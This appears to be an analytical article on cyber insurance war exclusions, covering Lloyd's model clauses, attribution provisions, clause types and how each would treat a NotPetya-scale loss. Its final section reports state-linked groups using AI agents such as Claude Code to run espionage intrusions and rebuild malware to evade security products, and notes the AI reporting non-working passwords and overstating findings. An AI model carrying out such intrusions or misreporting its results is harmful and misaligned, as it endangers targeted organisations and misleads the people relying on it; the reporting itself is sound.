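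The clauses separately set a minimum level of harm. They exclude a cyber operation that has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning through damage to an essential service. An essential service is one that a state's vital functions depend on, and the clauses list examples including banks and the financial system behind them, health services and utilities. They do not define "major detrimental impact".

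The four clauses differ in how much of the remaining state activity they leave insured, as the table shows. Cover always depends on the policy's other terms.

| Clause | War, and cyber operations during a war | Retaliation between named powers | Major detrimental impact on a state | Other state cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMA5564 (No. 1) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
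| LMA5565 (No. 2) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered up to special limits |
| LMA5566 (No. 3) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| LMA5567 (No. 4) | Excluded | Excluded if at least two of the named powers suffer a major detrimental impact | Excluded, except for computers outside the affected state | Covered |

LMA5565 has blanks for the special limits. If nobody fills them in, the policy covers no state cyber operations, so the clause has the same effect as LMA5564. LMA5566 is the same as LMA5565 but without the special limits.

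The named powers are China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Beecroft (2022), in *Insurers Stake Out Their Ground for Covering State Cyber Attacks*, thought the drafters had chosen them for the size of the possible insurance losses and for their ability to attack one another. Beecroft, who had worked on emerging risks at Lloyd's, broadly defended the clauses but doubted this part of them, because states often keep their cyber operations ambiguous on purpose and an insurer might find it very hard to prove that one operation was retaliation for another.

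LMA5567 exempts a "bystanding cyber asset" only from its exclusion for major detrimental impact. The term means a computer system used by the policyholder or one of its suppliers that is affected by an operation but is not in a state suffering that impact. Suppose a state attack shuts down the banks and power supply of one country and spreads to a German manufacturer with a factory there. The manufacturer would lose cover for its computers in that country but keep it for those in Germany. If the same malware were part of a war, or of an exchange that had crippled both Russia and the United States, other exclusions would apply and the manufacturer would lose its cover in Germany too.

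### Who decides that a state was responsible

All four 2021 clauses contain the same provision on attribution. The "primary but not exclusive factor" is whether the government of the country where the affected computer is physically located, including its intelligence and security services, blames another state or those acting on its behalf. If hackers attack an American company's server in Ireland, the Irish government's view counts most. An attack on a worldwide network could involve dozens of governments, and the provision has no rule for disagreements between them. Because the factor is not exclusive, a policyholder can still bring evidence against the government's finding.

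Until that government has given a view, the insurer may rely on "an inference which is objectively reasonable" that a state was responsible, and "during this period no loss shall be paid." The inference does not decide the claim, but the insurer can withhold payment until the government gives its view. Read literally, the clause stops payment even if the insurer has drawn no such inference, although a court would probably not let an insurer withhold payment for an ordinary ransomware attack on that basis. A company with no working computers needs money within weeks, but Western governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya.

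Under the last part of the provision, the insurer must prove attribution from whatever other evidence is available if the government takes "an unreasonable length of time", makes no attribution or declares that it cannot make one. The drafters did not say how long is unreasonable.

LMA5567 puts the burden of proving the exclusion on the insurer. An insurer that relies on major detrimental impact must therefore show that a state was behind the operation, that the operation had that impact, and that it caused the loss. The broker Lockton called proving attribution a difficult burden in *War exclusions in cyber policies*.

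Marsh, a larger broker, took the opposite view. In early 2022 its paper *A cyber continuum* called the burden on insurers "too low, too ambiguous, and too skewed in favour of insurers". An insurer could rely on a government statement even if it was inaccurate or politically motivated, and the clauses did not explain who would judge whether an inference was reasonable. Marsh feared that insurers would search for any casual remark by an official that might justify refusing a claim. This fear looks overstated for a trial, where the insurer would still have to persuade a judge. Marsh's argument is stronger for the period before a trial, because the freeze on payment would push a company short of cash to settle for less.

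Marsh also objected that the phrase "happening through" could extend the chain of causation too far. It said the definition of a cyber operation resembled the one in the *Tallinn Manual* but left out the manual's threshold for when an operation amounts to warfare. It also argued that losses from spying between states should stay insured.

Jean Bayon de La Tour, Marsh's head of cyber for continental Europe, objected in Commercial Risk's *Marsh rejects LMA cyberwar exclusions* that insurers have no means to attribute attacks themselves and that governments may have political motives. He preferred an official finding by a body such as the United Nations or NATO. That would reduce the influence of any single government, but it would probably make attributions rarer and slower, because Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council and NATO acts by consensus.

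Beecroft worried that if insurance payments depend on attribution, private firms might start selling quick findings of doubtful quality, which could harm relations between states. He nonetheless credited the drafters with recognising that victims cannot wait indefinitely for a government to attribute an attack. The provision lets a claim proceed without a government's attribution, but the victim remains unpaid until then.

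These disputes raise the question of why the exclusion should depend on attribution. Insurers fear accumulation, and a worm written by criminals could hit as many policyholders at once as one written by an army. Bayon de La Tour suggested capping how long policies pay for interrupted business. Beecroft pointed to an earlier proposal from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank where he was by then a scholar, to exclude any "cyber catastrophe" regardless of its cause. He thought insurers would prefer to draw the line by scale, but there was no accepted measure of the harm a cyber event does. Insurers instead defined a few kinds of disaster by cause, so they have to prove the cause.

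### Bulletin Y5381 and its five requirements

Few insurers used the new clauses at first. On a panel reported in Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* (2022), Helga Munger, a claims manager at the reinsurer Munich Re, called them the best she had seen but not the only ones that would work. Julian Miller, a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, thought LMA5564 would suit the many policies that include some cyber cover but aren't standalone cyber policies. The broker Howden, in *State-sponsored Cyber Attacks*, blamed the slow start on resistance from brokers and policyholders. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had made the question of how to exclude state-backed cyberattacks more pressing.

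Lloyd's then made an exclusion compulsory through Market Bulletin Y5381, published on 16 August 2022. As Clifford Chance explained in *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023), all standalone cyber policies that began or were renewed from 31 March 2023 had to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise.

Lloyd's argued in the bulletin, quoted in Computing's *No cyber insurance for state attacks is 'responsible'*, that states may attack outside any war involving physical force, and that such attacks can spread and threaten insurers in much the same way as war. It warned that losses could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb". The PRA's 2018 survey gives this some support, because in insurers' own stress tests of policies that expressly covered cyber losses, a single event could cost several times a year's cyber premiums. But the insurers'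 figures varied widely, which Sweeney blamed on poor data and immature models.

The exclusion had to meet five minimum requirements, which Lloyd's listed for the Treasury committee. It must:

1. exclude losses from war, declared or not, if the policy has no separate war exclusion;
2. exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities;
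3. make clear whether the policy covers computer systems outside the impaired state;
4. set out a "robust basis" on which the parties agree how to attribute an attack to one or more states;
5. define all key terms clearly.

These are minimums, so a syndicate could exclude more, as LMA5564 does. It could also still cover state-backed attacks that fall short of significant impairment, and collateral damage in other countries even when an attack exceeds that threshold. Computing nevertheless reported that Lloyd's would no longer pay out for state-backed attacks. Andrew Hill of the broker WTW called this kind of reporting "deeply unhelpful" in Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023). He said nobody was using LMA5564, the only model clause that excludes every state attack, and that LMA5567 was the most common choice.

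Lloyd's allowed syndicates to write their own wording if they had it legally reviewed. After talking to Lloyd's, Marsh reported that the method of attribution did not have to appear in the exclusion. That weakened the fourth requirement considerably, since the parties might agree on a "robust basis" for attribution that the customer could not find in the clause.

The model clauses are also hard to reconcile with the duty to define key terms. Lloyd's asked for an exclusion based on significant impairment but accepted the LMA's wording, which is based on major detrimental impact. Nobody has defined either phrase, and no court has decided whether they mean the same thing.

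### The A and B versions of January 2023

The LMA revised all four clauses in January 2023, with help from Munich Re, Marsh and the broker Aon, and issued each in an A and a B version. The new *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, LMA5567A, is shorter than the original and drops the list of named powers and the exclusion for retaliation. It now excludes a cyber operation that is part of a war "or the immediate preparation for a war", and one that turns a state into an "impacted state", a new name for the old test of major detrimental impact. It defines war as "armed conflict involving physical force", without the earlier references to confiscation.

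The revised definition requires a closer link to a state, which must have carried out the operation itself or directed or controlled whoever did. Aaron Le Marquer, a lawyer for policyholders, had warned in City A.M.'s *Lloyd's of London says state-backed cyberattack policy is 'responsible'* that the unclear earlier phrase "by or on behalf of a state" could lead insurers to refuse claims. An insurer probably could not use the revised exclusion for an attack by hackers who target a government's enemies out of patriotism and without orders. Under the old wording, it could at least have argued that they acted on the government's behalf.

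The definition is wider in other ways. It now includes copying or removing information, so espionage counts as a cyber operation, contrary to what Marsh had wanted. It also no longer requires the target to be in another state. The wider definition matters most under LMA5564A, which still excludes every cyber operation, so it would exclude a foreign intelligence service's theft of customer records. LMA5567A would normally still cover the theft, because stealing records rarely stops a state from functioning.

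The LMA also narrowed the causal wording. The exclusion still covers loss arising "directly or indirectly" from war, but for cyber operations it covers only loss arising from the operation, and the LMA removed the phrase "happening through". The insurer can refuse only "that part" of a loss that comes from an excluded event. If a state's malware and an unrelated criminal break-in hit a company in the same week, the insurer must separate the two losses and pay for the loss from the break-in.

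The A versions replace the old attribution provision with one paragraph. Both sides must consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include a formal attribution by the government of the country where the affected computer is located. The insurer still has the same burden of proof. A government's finding is now only one kind of evidence, and the A versions drop the freeze on payment, so the question of what counts as unreasonable delay no longer arises. This resolves the most serious of Marsh's objections, but it hardly provides the "robust basis" that Lloyd's had asked for, because if the parties disagree about the evidence, a court or arbitrator has to decide.

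The B versions, such as LMA5567B, omit the attribution paragraph. Under the ordinary rule, the insurer must still prove that the exclusion applies. According to the LMA's list *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a syndicate that uses a B version must tell Lloyd's how it expects to deal with attribution, but the list includes no duty to tell the customer.

Latham & Watkins, an American law firm, advised policyholders in *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies* (2023) that the B versions were better for them because the A versions gave Lloyd's discretion to decide whether a state was responsible. The A versions give Lloyd's no such discretion, and the only parties they mention are the insured and the insurer. The firm also thought LMA5566 appeared to exclude the most, but LMA5564 excludes everything LMA5566 does and all other state cyber operations. A company's risk manager may well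 misread the clauses too, since lawyers who specialise in insurance disputes have done so.

### Major detrimental impact

The revision left "major detrimental impact" undefined, which became the main complaint about the clauses. Patrick Davison, the LMA's underwriting director, told Insurance Journal that a definition would probably have become a list of event types, which the drafters thought was the wrong approach. Munger said they had worked from sources such as British guidelines on critical national infrastructure, which showed how severe an impact had to be. The guidelines may help an underwriter, but they are not in the policy, and a judge interpreting the contract will not necessarily look at them. When Dyson (2023) asked Brian Warszona of Marsh about the term in the summer, he said, "We still don't have an explanation for that."

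Insurers tried to reassure buyers that only severe attacks would trigger the clauses. Howden reported that the LMA and several insurers had said no attack so far had done enough harm to do so. The insurer Beazley, in *Leaders need to lead on catastrophic cyber*, stated that individual state attacks outside a war remained covered unless they did major harm to essential services. Such statements could embarrass an insurer that later argued for a low threshold, but they are not part of the customer's contract.

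The Australian law firm Allens, in *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), worried that a bank or a hospital could lose its cover because it worked in an essential industry and suffered a significant attack. A WTW report described by Dyson listed a similar belief among common misconceptions about the clauses. WTW is right about most companies, because the test is whether the attack impairs the state, and one hospital's failure would not. But Allens' worry is sound for a company that runs a country's power grid or payment system. An attack on that company alone could impair the state, leaving the company without cover for the attack it most needed to insure against.

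### Insurers outside Lloyd's

Insurers outside Lloyd's did not have to adopt the exclusion. According to Hill, the influential American market was still relying on NMA464-type exclusions, which caused problems for large buyers. A large company usually buys its cover in layers from several insurers, and he said some of his clients had faced five, six or seven different war exclusions in one programme. After a state attack, the insurer of the first $10 million might have to pay while the insurer of the next $10 million did not.

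Latham & Watkins told policyholders to use this competition by negotiating the exclusion or buying from insurers that had kept their old wording. The advice made some sense for an American buyer in May 2023, when the New Jersey appeal court read an old property exclusion narrowly in Merck's favour. Howden, however, had argued that traditional exclusions might already apply to a broader range of state attacks than people assumed. Neither view was certain to hold up in court, because no court had applied a war exclusion in a standalone cyber policy to a state attack.

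John Neal, the chief executive of Lloyd's, accepted that the exclusion could cost the market some income but said Lloyd's could not go on "debating the cover at the point of loss", as insurers had done over business interruption claims. Josephine Wolff, a professor at Tufts University, had warned that companies might stop buying cyber insurance if it did not cover state attacks. The early evidence does not show this happening. Beazley, which had changed its wording before most rivals, lost customers to insurers with looser clauses, but Intelligent Insurer's *Beazley hungry for more cyber cover as market pulls past wording glitch* reported its chief executive's view in 2023 that the effect was fading. Munich Re's support was also important because cyber insurers depend heavily on reinsurance. Dyson noted WTW's view that reinsurers could bring insurers closer together if they made a Lloyd's-compliant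 exclusion a condition of their own cover.

Patrick Tiernan, then chief of markets at Lloyd's, disliked the word "exclusion" and told journalists in 2023, "We class it as separation." Lloyd's wanted syndicates to take the most severe state-backed attacks out of ordinary cyber policies and sell cover for them separately, so they could measure the risk and charge for it. A syndicate that kept such cover in its ordinary policies would need more capital, and Lloyd's would count its exposure as the full limit of every policy unless the syndicate could prove it was lower.

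This answers the charge that Lloyd's was avoiding the risk only if customers can buy the separate cover, and Tiernan admitted that new products had been slow to appear. In the meantime Lloyd's had granted exemptions in exceptional cases. Some underwriters used them more broadly than it had intended, and Tiernan complained of an "unfair bifurcation" between syndicates that followed the spirit of the rules and those that kept mixing the two kinds of cover. In May 2024 Lloyd's revised its requirements in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024).

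## The clauses in use since 2024 and what each would have done to a NotPetya loss

Lloyd's published the revised requirements as Market Bulletin Y5433 on 14 May 2024. The bulletin kept the 2022 minimum requirements and sorted the market's clauses into seven types. By then syndicates, brokers and insurers outside Lloyd's had written dozens of exclusions. A compliant clause might exclude every state attack, or only the worst attacks and only in the country they crippled, so Lloyd's could learn little about how much a syndicate could lose on a policy from knowing that it complied.

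Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's categorises cyber war wordings in aggregation clarity push* reported that Lloyd's had sorted the clauses by aggregation (accumulation) risk. According to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), Lloyd's had phased in these types from 31 October 2023, so the bulletin mainly added bans and deadlines to a system syndicates already knew.

In the bulletin, Lloyd's conceded that states are not the only source of losses across the whole market, and that many state attacks would not cause such losses. It singled out states because they may attack to stop another state functioning, and so may design their attacks to cause large-scale failures. That reasoning supports an exclusion for losses in the country under attack, but it is weaker for losses elsewhere, since NotPetya spread abroad through company networks whether or not Russia intended it.

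### The seven types

| Type | What the clause excludes | Lloyd's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyberattacks, in war or outside it | Allowed |
| 2 | State-backed attacks that are part of a war, and all losses from other state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
| 3 | As Type 2, but losses outside the impaired state stay covered if the attack is not part of a war | Allowed |
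| 4 | As Type 3, but losses outside the warring states stay covered even if the attack is part of a war | Ban from 1 January 2025 |
| 5 | As Type 2 or 3, but with two substitutes for significant impairment: a state's use of force in response, and broad infrastructure impact | Allowed |
| 6 | Varies; these clauses fall short of the rules, but Lloyd's gave temporary permission for them | Allowed until the permission expires |
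| 7 | Varies; these clauses do not comply, or the policy has no clause | Ban from 1 July 2024 for insurance and 1 January 2025 for reinsurance |

The customer keeps progressively more cover from Type 1 to Type 4. Type 5 uses different tests, and Types 6 and 7 classify a clause by its standing with Lloyd's, whatever its content.

Of the Lloyd's Market Association's (LMA's) own model clauses, LMA5564 is Type 1, LMA5565 and LMA5566 are Type 2, and LMA5567 is Type 3. Type 3 accounts for 20 of the 31 entries in the list the LMA published in September 2025, including wordings from Beazley, AIG, Zurich and Aon. The LMA checks whether a clause meets Lloyd's requirements but does not advise whether it will work as an exclusion. It warns that this depends on the law that governs the policy and on whether a court or an arbitrator hears the dispute.

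Type 4 is the only compliant type that Lloyd's banned. The leading example was a clause from the broker Marsh, which restored cover for a cyberattack in a war if the loss fell outside the countries at war. Lloyd's said such cover was outside its "standard risk appetite". For most of 2024, only syndicates it rated "Advanced" could use a Type 4 clause, and only to renew existing policies without raising the limit. Since 1 January 2025, syndicates that cover cyberattacks in a conventional war have had to do so in clear and separate terms, for example as a standalone product. Lloyd's wanted syndicates to price this cover separately, and wanted the same for cover against the most severe attacks outside a war.

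The bulletin also affects insurers outside Lloyd's, because many of them buy reinsurance from syndicates. From 1 January 2025 syndicates could no longer take on or renew treaty reinsurance, which covers an insurer's whole book of policies, on the basis of Type 4 or Type 7 clauses. An American insurer that kept a non-compliant exclusion could still sell policies containing it, but would have to find reinsurers outside Lloyd's or keep more of the risk itself.

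### How Type 5 works

Chubb's *Cyber ERM V2.2 Policy Documents* (2022), the wording that one of the largest American insurers uses abroad, shows how differently a Type 5 policy can work. Its war exclusion applies to a cyberattack by a state or state-sponsored group if the attack causes, or is cited as a reason for, another government's order to use force, a formal declaration of war, a UN Security Council resolution authorising force or economic sanctions, or military action by NATO or a similar alliance. It also excludes later attacks with the same underlying cause.

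These tests replace a vague phrase with public events that a court can check, but they make cover depend on what politicians do after the attack. A factory that lost its computers to a cyberattack in June could lose its cover in August if a president ordered an air strike and mentioned the cyberattack in a speech.

A separate exclusion removes cover for any loss caused by the failure of infrastructure that a third party runs: electricity, water, telecommunications, the internet's basic systems, satellites and payment platforms. The insurer does not have to show that a state was involved, which avoids the hardest questions of proof, but the customer also loses cover for many events that have nothing to do with war. If criminals shut down a payment network, for example, a shop that could not take cards would have no cover for its lost sales.

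### Merck's loss under each type

The table shows how much of Merck's NotPetya loss each type of clause would exclude, before any deductible. The calculation assumes that in 2017 Merck held standalone cyber policies, each containing one of the clauses in use today, with limits high enough for the whole $1.4 billion it claimed. It also assumes that 5 per cent of the loss, or $70 million, came from computers in Ukraine, and that the other $1.33 billion came from computers in countries that were neither at war nor impaired. The 5 per cent is invented, as is the assumption that Merck lost nothing in Russia. Finally, the calculation assumes that the insurers proved that the Russian military launched NotPetya, which no court ever decided.

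| Type | NotPetya was part of the Russia–Ukraine war | It was not, but it significantly impaired Ukraine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | Nothing |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | $70 million | Nothing |
| 4 | $70 million | $70 million | Nothing |
| 5 | $1.4 billion on Lloyd's description of the type; perhaps nothing under Chubb's wording | Nothing, unless a state responded with force or outside infrastructure failed | Nothing |

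Under Type 1, the insurer needs to prove only that a state was responsible. Under the other types, the result depends on whether NotPetya was part of a war and whether it significantly impaired Ukraine. Under Types 3 and 4, it also depends on where Merck's computers were located.

Type 3 matters most because it is the most common. Under it, a finding that NotPetya was part of the war would cost Merck a further $1.33 billion, because the exception for computers outside an impaired state, as in the original LMA5567, does not apply to attacks carried out as part of a war. Damage to a computer in New Jersey would be excluded, just like damage to one in Kyiv.

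The insurance broker Lockton reads such clauses more generously. *Cyber insurance* gives the example of a company from a neutral country with offices in a country at war. An enemy state attacks those offices, and the malware spreads through the company's network and shuts down its offices worldwide. Lockton thinks the insurer would probably exclude the loss in the warring country, but losses elsewhere "may not be excluded as there is no direct connection to the war".

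Lockton's view is hard to reconcile with LMA5567A, which excludes loss arising from an operation "carried out as part of a war". The test applies to the operation, and malware that spreads abroad is part of the same operation. Type 4 would also have little purpose if Type 3 already covered losses outside the warring states. Still, courts read exclusions narrowly, and the tighter causal wording of the 2023 versions gives a policyholder some room to argue that collateral damage falls outside the exclusion. On the wording alone, the insurer has the better case, and a buyer should not rely on Lockton's view unless the insurer has agreed to it in writing.

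The two Type 5 entries for a war differ because Lloyd's describes the type as excluding attacks that are part of a war, as Types 2 and 3 do, but Chubb's exclusion depends on formal responses. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had declared war by June 2017, and no government is known to have answered NotPetya with force. Chubb would have been left with its exclusion for civil war, rebellion and insurrection, which it might have tried to apply to the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The infrastructure exclusion would not have helped Chubb much, because the malware wiped Merck's own machines and entered through a supplier of accounting software, not of electricity or internet access.

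### Was NotPetya part of a war, and did it impair Ukraine?

Fighting had gone on in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and it would meet the model clauses' definition of war if an insurer could show that Russian forces took part. The insurer would still have to prove that NotPetya was "part of" the conflict, a phrase the clauses do not define.

There is fairly good evidence for this, and the former American officials who supported Merck's insurers had already set out much of it. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, an article that favours the insurers, criticised the New Jersey judges for drawing an "arbitrary differentiation" between physical and cyber warfare. Insurers no longer need that argument under the new clauses, which expressly include cyber operations. The policyholder would answer that wiping accounting computers did not visibly help any soldier. Lockton makes a similar point with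 two hypothetical victims in a country at war. It thinks an attack on a weapons maker would probably be part of the war, but an attack on a drinks manufacturer would probably not. This distinction is a sensible guide to what an insurer could prove, but it is a doubtful reading of the clause, since a state may attack ordinary businesses precisely to weaken its enemy.

Impairment would be harder to prove, because the LMA and several insurers have given assurances that no past attack was severe enough. Ukraine's government and economy kept working despite great disruption. Simmons & Simmons asked how long an impairment must last and whether the exclusion still applies if a state recovers quickly, but nobody has answered either question.

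For Merck, the $70 million result that the location exception is meant to produce is probably the least likely of the three under a Type 3 clause. If the insurer proved that the attack was part of the war, Merck would lose all cover. If it did not, it would probably fail to prove impairment too, and Merck would be fully covered.

Early expectations are mostly that insurers would pay. S&P Global reported that specialist cyber policies did pay for NotPetya. United Policyholders' *Court ruled insurers could not rely on exclusion* cited an expert who thought in 2023 that an equivalent attack would still trigger many payouts. Lockton knew of no claim under a cyber policy that an insurer had refused because of a war exclusion. But this record comes mostly from attacks whose losses the market could afford, so it is weaker evidence of what insurers would do if claims were large enough to endanger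 them.

### Where the computers stood

The location exception in LMA5567A depends on where the affected computer is, not where the office is or where the sale was lost. If a factory in Pennsylvania stopped because its own machines were wiped, the loss would be covered in the second case in the table, where Ukraine is impaired but the attack is not part of a war. If the same factory stopped only because it depended on a server in Kyiv, the loss would be part of the excluded $70 million. The LMA's definition of a computer system includes cloud infrastructure, so a company may need to know which data centre held its files.

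The excluded share would also grow if the attack impaired more countries. If NotPetya had significantly impaired the United States as well as Ukraine, a Type 3 clause would have excluded at least $1.12 billion on top of the $70 million, because over 80 per cent of Merck's losses arose in the United States.

The Pennsylvania factory might have stopped both because its own machines were wiped and because the server in Kyiv was down. Under an English rule known as the *Wayne Tank* principle, if a loss has two concurrent causes and the policy excludes one of them, the insurer does not have to pay. *The Policyholder Review 2026* (2026), by Stewarts, a law firm that acts only for policyholders, describes two recent English decisions that applied or endorsed the rule. In the University of Exeter's case, the Court of Appeal held that a war that had ended before the damaged buildings were built was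 still a concurrent cause of the damage. In *AerCap v AIG* (2025), the judge thought the rule would hold even if each cause could have produced the loss alone.

The words "that part" in the LMA clauses soften the rule when the parties can separate the two losses, as with two factories. If one factory stands idle for two reasons, an insurer could argue that the loss can't be separated and that it owes nothing.

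### Wordings outside Lloyd's

Several insurers outside Lloyd's have adopted wordings close to the LMA's. In January 2024 a Texas insurer replaced the old exclusion in one of its cyber policies with Houston Casualty Company's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2024), which excludes war and cyber operations that are part of a war. Insurers have a commercial reason to adopt such wordings, because large programmes often combine company insurers with Lloyd's syndicates, and a syndicate can join only if its own share has a compliant clause.

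Beazley's *War and Cyber War Exclusion* (2023), written for its American company, is Type 3 but adds emergency services, food, energy and transport to LMA5567A's examples of essential services. This gives an insurer more ways to show that an attack impaired a state. Other Type 3 wordings, three from AIG and one from Zurich, are more favourable to the policyholder because they do not apply the impairment exclusion to an attack that affects only that policyholder. Under these wordings, a company that ran a national power grid would keep its cover if an attack hit it alone, the case that had worried the law firm Allens.

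The reinsurer Munich Re, which helped revise the LMA clauses, has its own version, the *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023). It would give the same figures as Type 3 for Merck, but it relies on attribution by the government of the impaired state instead of the government of the country where the computer is located. In Merck's case, the impaired state would have been Ukraine, which blamed Russia months before the United States did.

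Other insurers have kept the old war wording. Helga Munger of Munich Re guessed in 2023 that some American insurers were waiting for the outcome of the Merck case, according to Insurance Journal. The case has since ended, but the old wording was still common outside Lloyd's in 2026.

Many older cyber policies also have an exception for "cyberterrorism", which restores the cover that the war exclusion removes. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) noted that some policies define the term broadly enough to include any attack on computers meant to cause harm for political or economic ends. If a court found that the war exclusion applied, it would then ask whether the exception restored the cover. NotPetya easily fits that broad definition, so under such a policy Merck might have recovered its whole loss even if a judge had called the attack an act of war.

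The old wording has no exception for computers in other countries, so the outcome of a claim is uncertain for both sides. Courts have usually read the wording narrowly, but its causal language is broad. Merck would probably have recovered everything, but it would have recovered nothing if it had lost the argument. The broker WTW observed in 2023 that some buyers prefer the vagueness because it might help them in a dispute. A Type 3 clause gives a buyer outside the warring countries more certainty only if the attack is not part of a war.

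### How many wordings there are

Lawyers and journalists often put the number of wordings at 48. Sellers's *Where is the line between war and cyber attack* reported that Aaron Le Marquer of Stewarts gave the Financial Times a figure of at least 48. The LMA's September 2025 list names 48 documents, which may be the source of the figure. Several are parts of a single wording, such as a policy and its separate infrastructure exclusion, and others differ only in whether they contain a paragraph on attribution. The list groups all 48 into 31 entries.

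The number of real choices is therefore smaller than 48, at least among approved wordings. But the count excludes wordings that insurers outside Lloyd's have never submitted for approval, including all the variants of the old clause. The small differences between wordings also matter, as those from Beazley, AIG and Munich Re show.

### Layers with different clauses

Differences between clauses matter most to companies that buy cover in layers. The Insurer's *Zywave cyber panel* reported in 2023 that large American buyers were struggling to tell the versions apart and to arrange their layers around the best one. Business Insurance's *Courts likely to determine coverage for state backed cyberattacks* (2022) predicted that some coverage lawsuits would come from programmes that mixed Lloyd's clauses with others.

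A hypothetical company loses $100 million in an attack like NotPetya, $5 million of it from computers in Ukraine. Four insurers each cover a $25 million layer of the loss. The bottom layer has a Type 3 clause, the next has Type 2, the third has the old wording and the top layer has Chubb's version of Type 5.

If the attack significantly impaired Ukraine but was not part of a war, the Type 3 insurer pays its full $25 million, because the loss outside Ukraine is far larger than its layer. The Type 2 insurer pays nothing. The third and fourth insurers have no exclusion that applies, so the company might expect $75 million in all. But many upper-layer policies pay only after the insurers beneath them have paid their limits. If these do, the third and fourth insurers don't pay either, and the company recovers only $25 million. Some policies avoid this by letting the customer pay the unpaid layer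 itself.

If the attack was part of a war, the first two insurers pay nothing. Whether the third has to pay depends on how a court reads an exclusion from the 1930s. The fourth might owe its full share because no government responded with force. The company would recover between nothing and $50 million. It might also have to argue in one case that the attack was not part of a war while another insurer tried to prove the opposite under a different law or before an arbitrator. A finding in one dispute would not necessarily bind the insurers in the others.

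Using the same clause in every layer would avoid the mismatch. WTW thought in 2023 that the chance of a single exclusion every insurer would support was remote, but one company can sometimes negotiate one for its own programme. Since July 2024 a Lloyd's syndicate has not been able to follow an insurer that uses the old wording, even if every other insurer in the programme has accepted it. A buyer must therefore do without Lloyd's to have NMA464 or something like it throughout, persuade the other insurers to adopt a compliant clause, or live with different clauses in different layers.

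## State attackers using AI since 2025 and the exclusion's tests

To refuse a claim under most of the clauses that Lloyd's allows, an insurer must prove that a state was behind the attack, and that the attack either formed part of a war or significantly impaired a state. Underwriters settled on these tests after NotPetya, which skilled intruders had spent months preparing. Since 2025, state-linked groups and some criminals have used AI systems to do much of that kind of work. The model clauses do not mention AI, so its use affects cover only if it changes what an insurer can prove or how much harm an attack does.

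### The campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic found a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Claude Code is an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself and operates other software. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

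Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In one example the AI worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several a second, so it measures activity rather than the importance of the work. The people who did the other 10 to 20 per cent made the decisions that an insurer would have to connect to a government.

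The AI also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but published no evidence for that conclusion. It described the operators as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and their targets as valuable for intelligence. Outsiders cannot test this description, which fits a state but does not rule out a contractor hoping to sell the information. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, more cautiously describes the group as a "likely China nexus" actor. That term could cover a ministry's own officers or freelancers who occasionally work for it. The difference could decide a claim under the LMA's revised clauses, which require at least state direction or control.

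### Reports from 2026

In November 2025 Google reported that hackers had begun to deploy malware that used AI to alter its behaviour while running. In February 2026 Google thought attackers were only beginning to take an interest in agents, but by May its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move to industrial-scale use. By September Google still had not seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

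Google reported a fully automated AI cyberattack on 16 November. Otto (2026) wrote in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system found and exploited software flaws with no person involved at any stage. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named no group or state, and called the hackers Russian-speaking because they had left comments in Russian in the code.

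Anthropic published a second set of cases in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The most extensive case was an operation that the company thought consistent with Russian state espionage and with Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, to reach guests such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it.

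Another case is harder to classify. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates in Hunan, used AI against about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. They collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, but they also attacked Chinese companies. One of the students was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security firm. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not say that any government had ordered it.

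*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published in October by the security company CrowdStrike, describes the widest campaign so far. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a China-linked group, and ARTEX is an open-source system of AI agents for testing network defences. The group used ARTEX with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a commercial model to target more than 200 organisations in eleven days. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, and notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or a victim.

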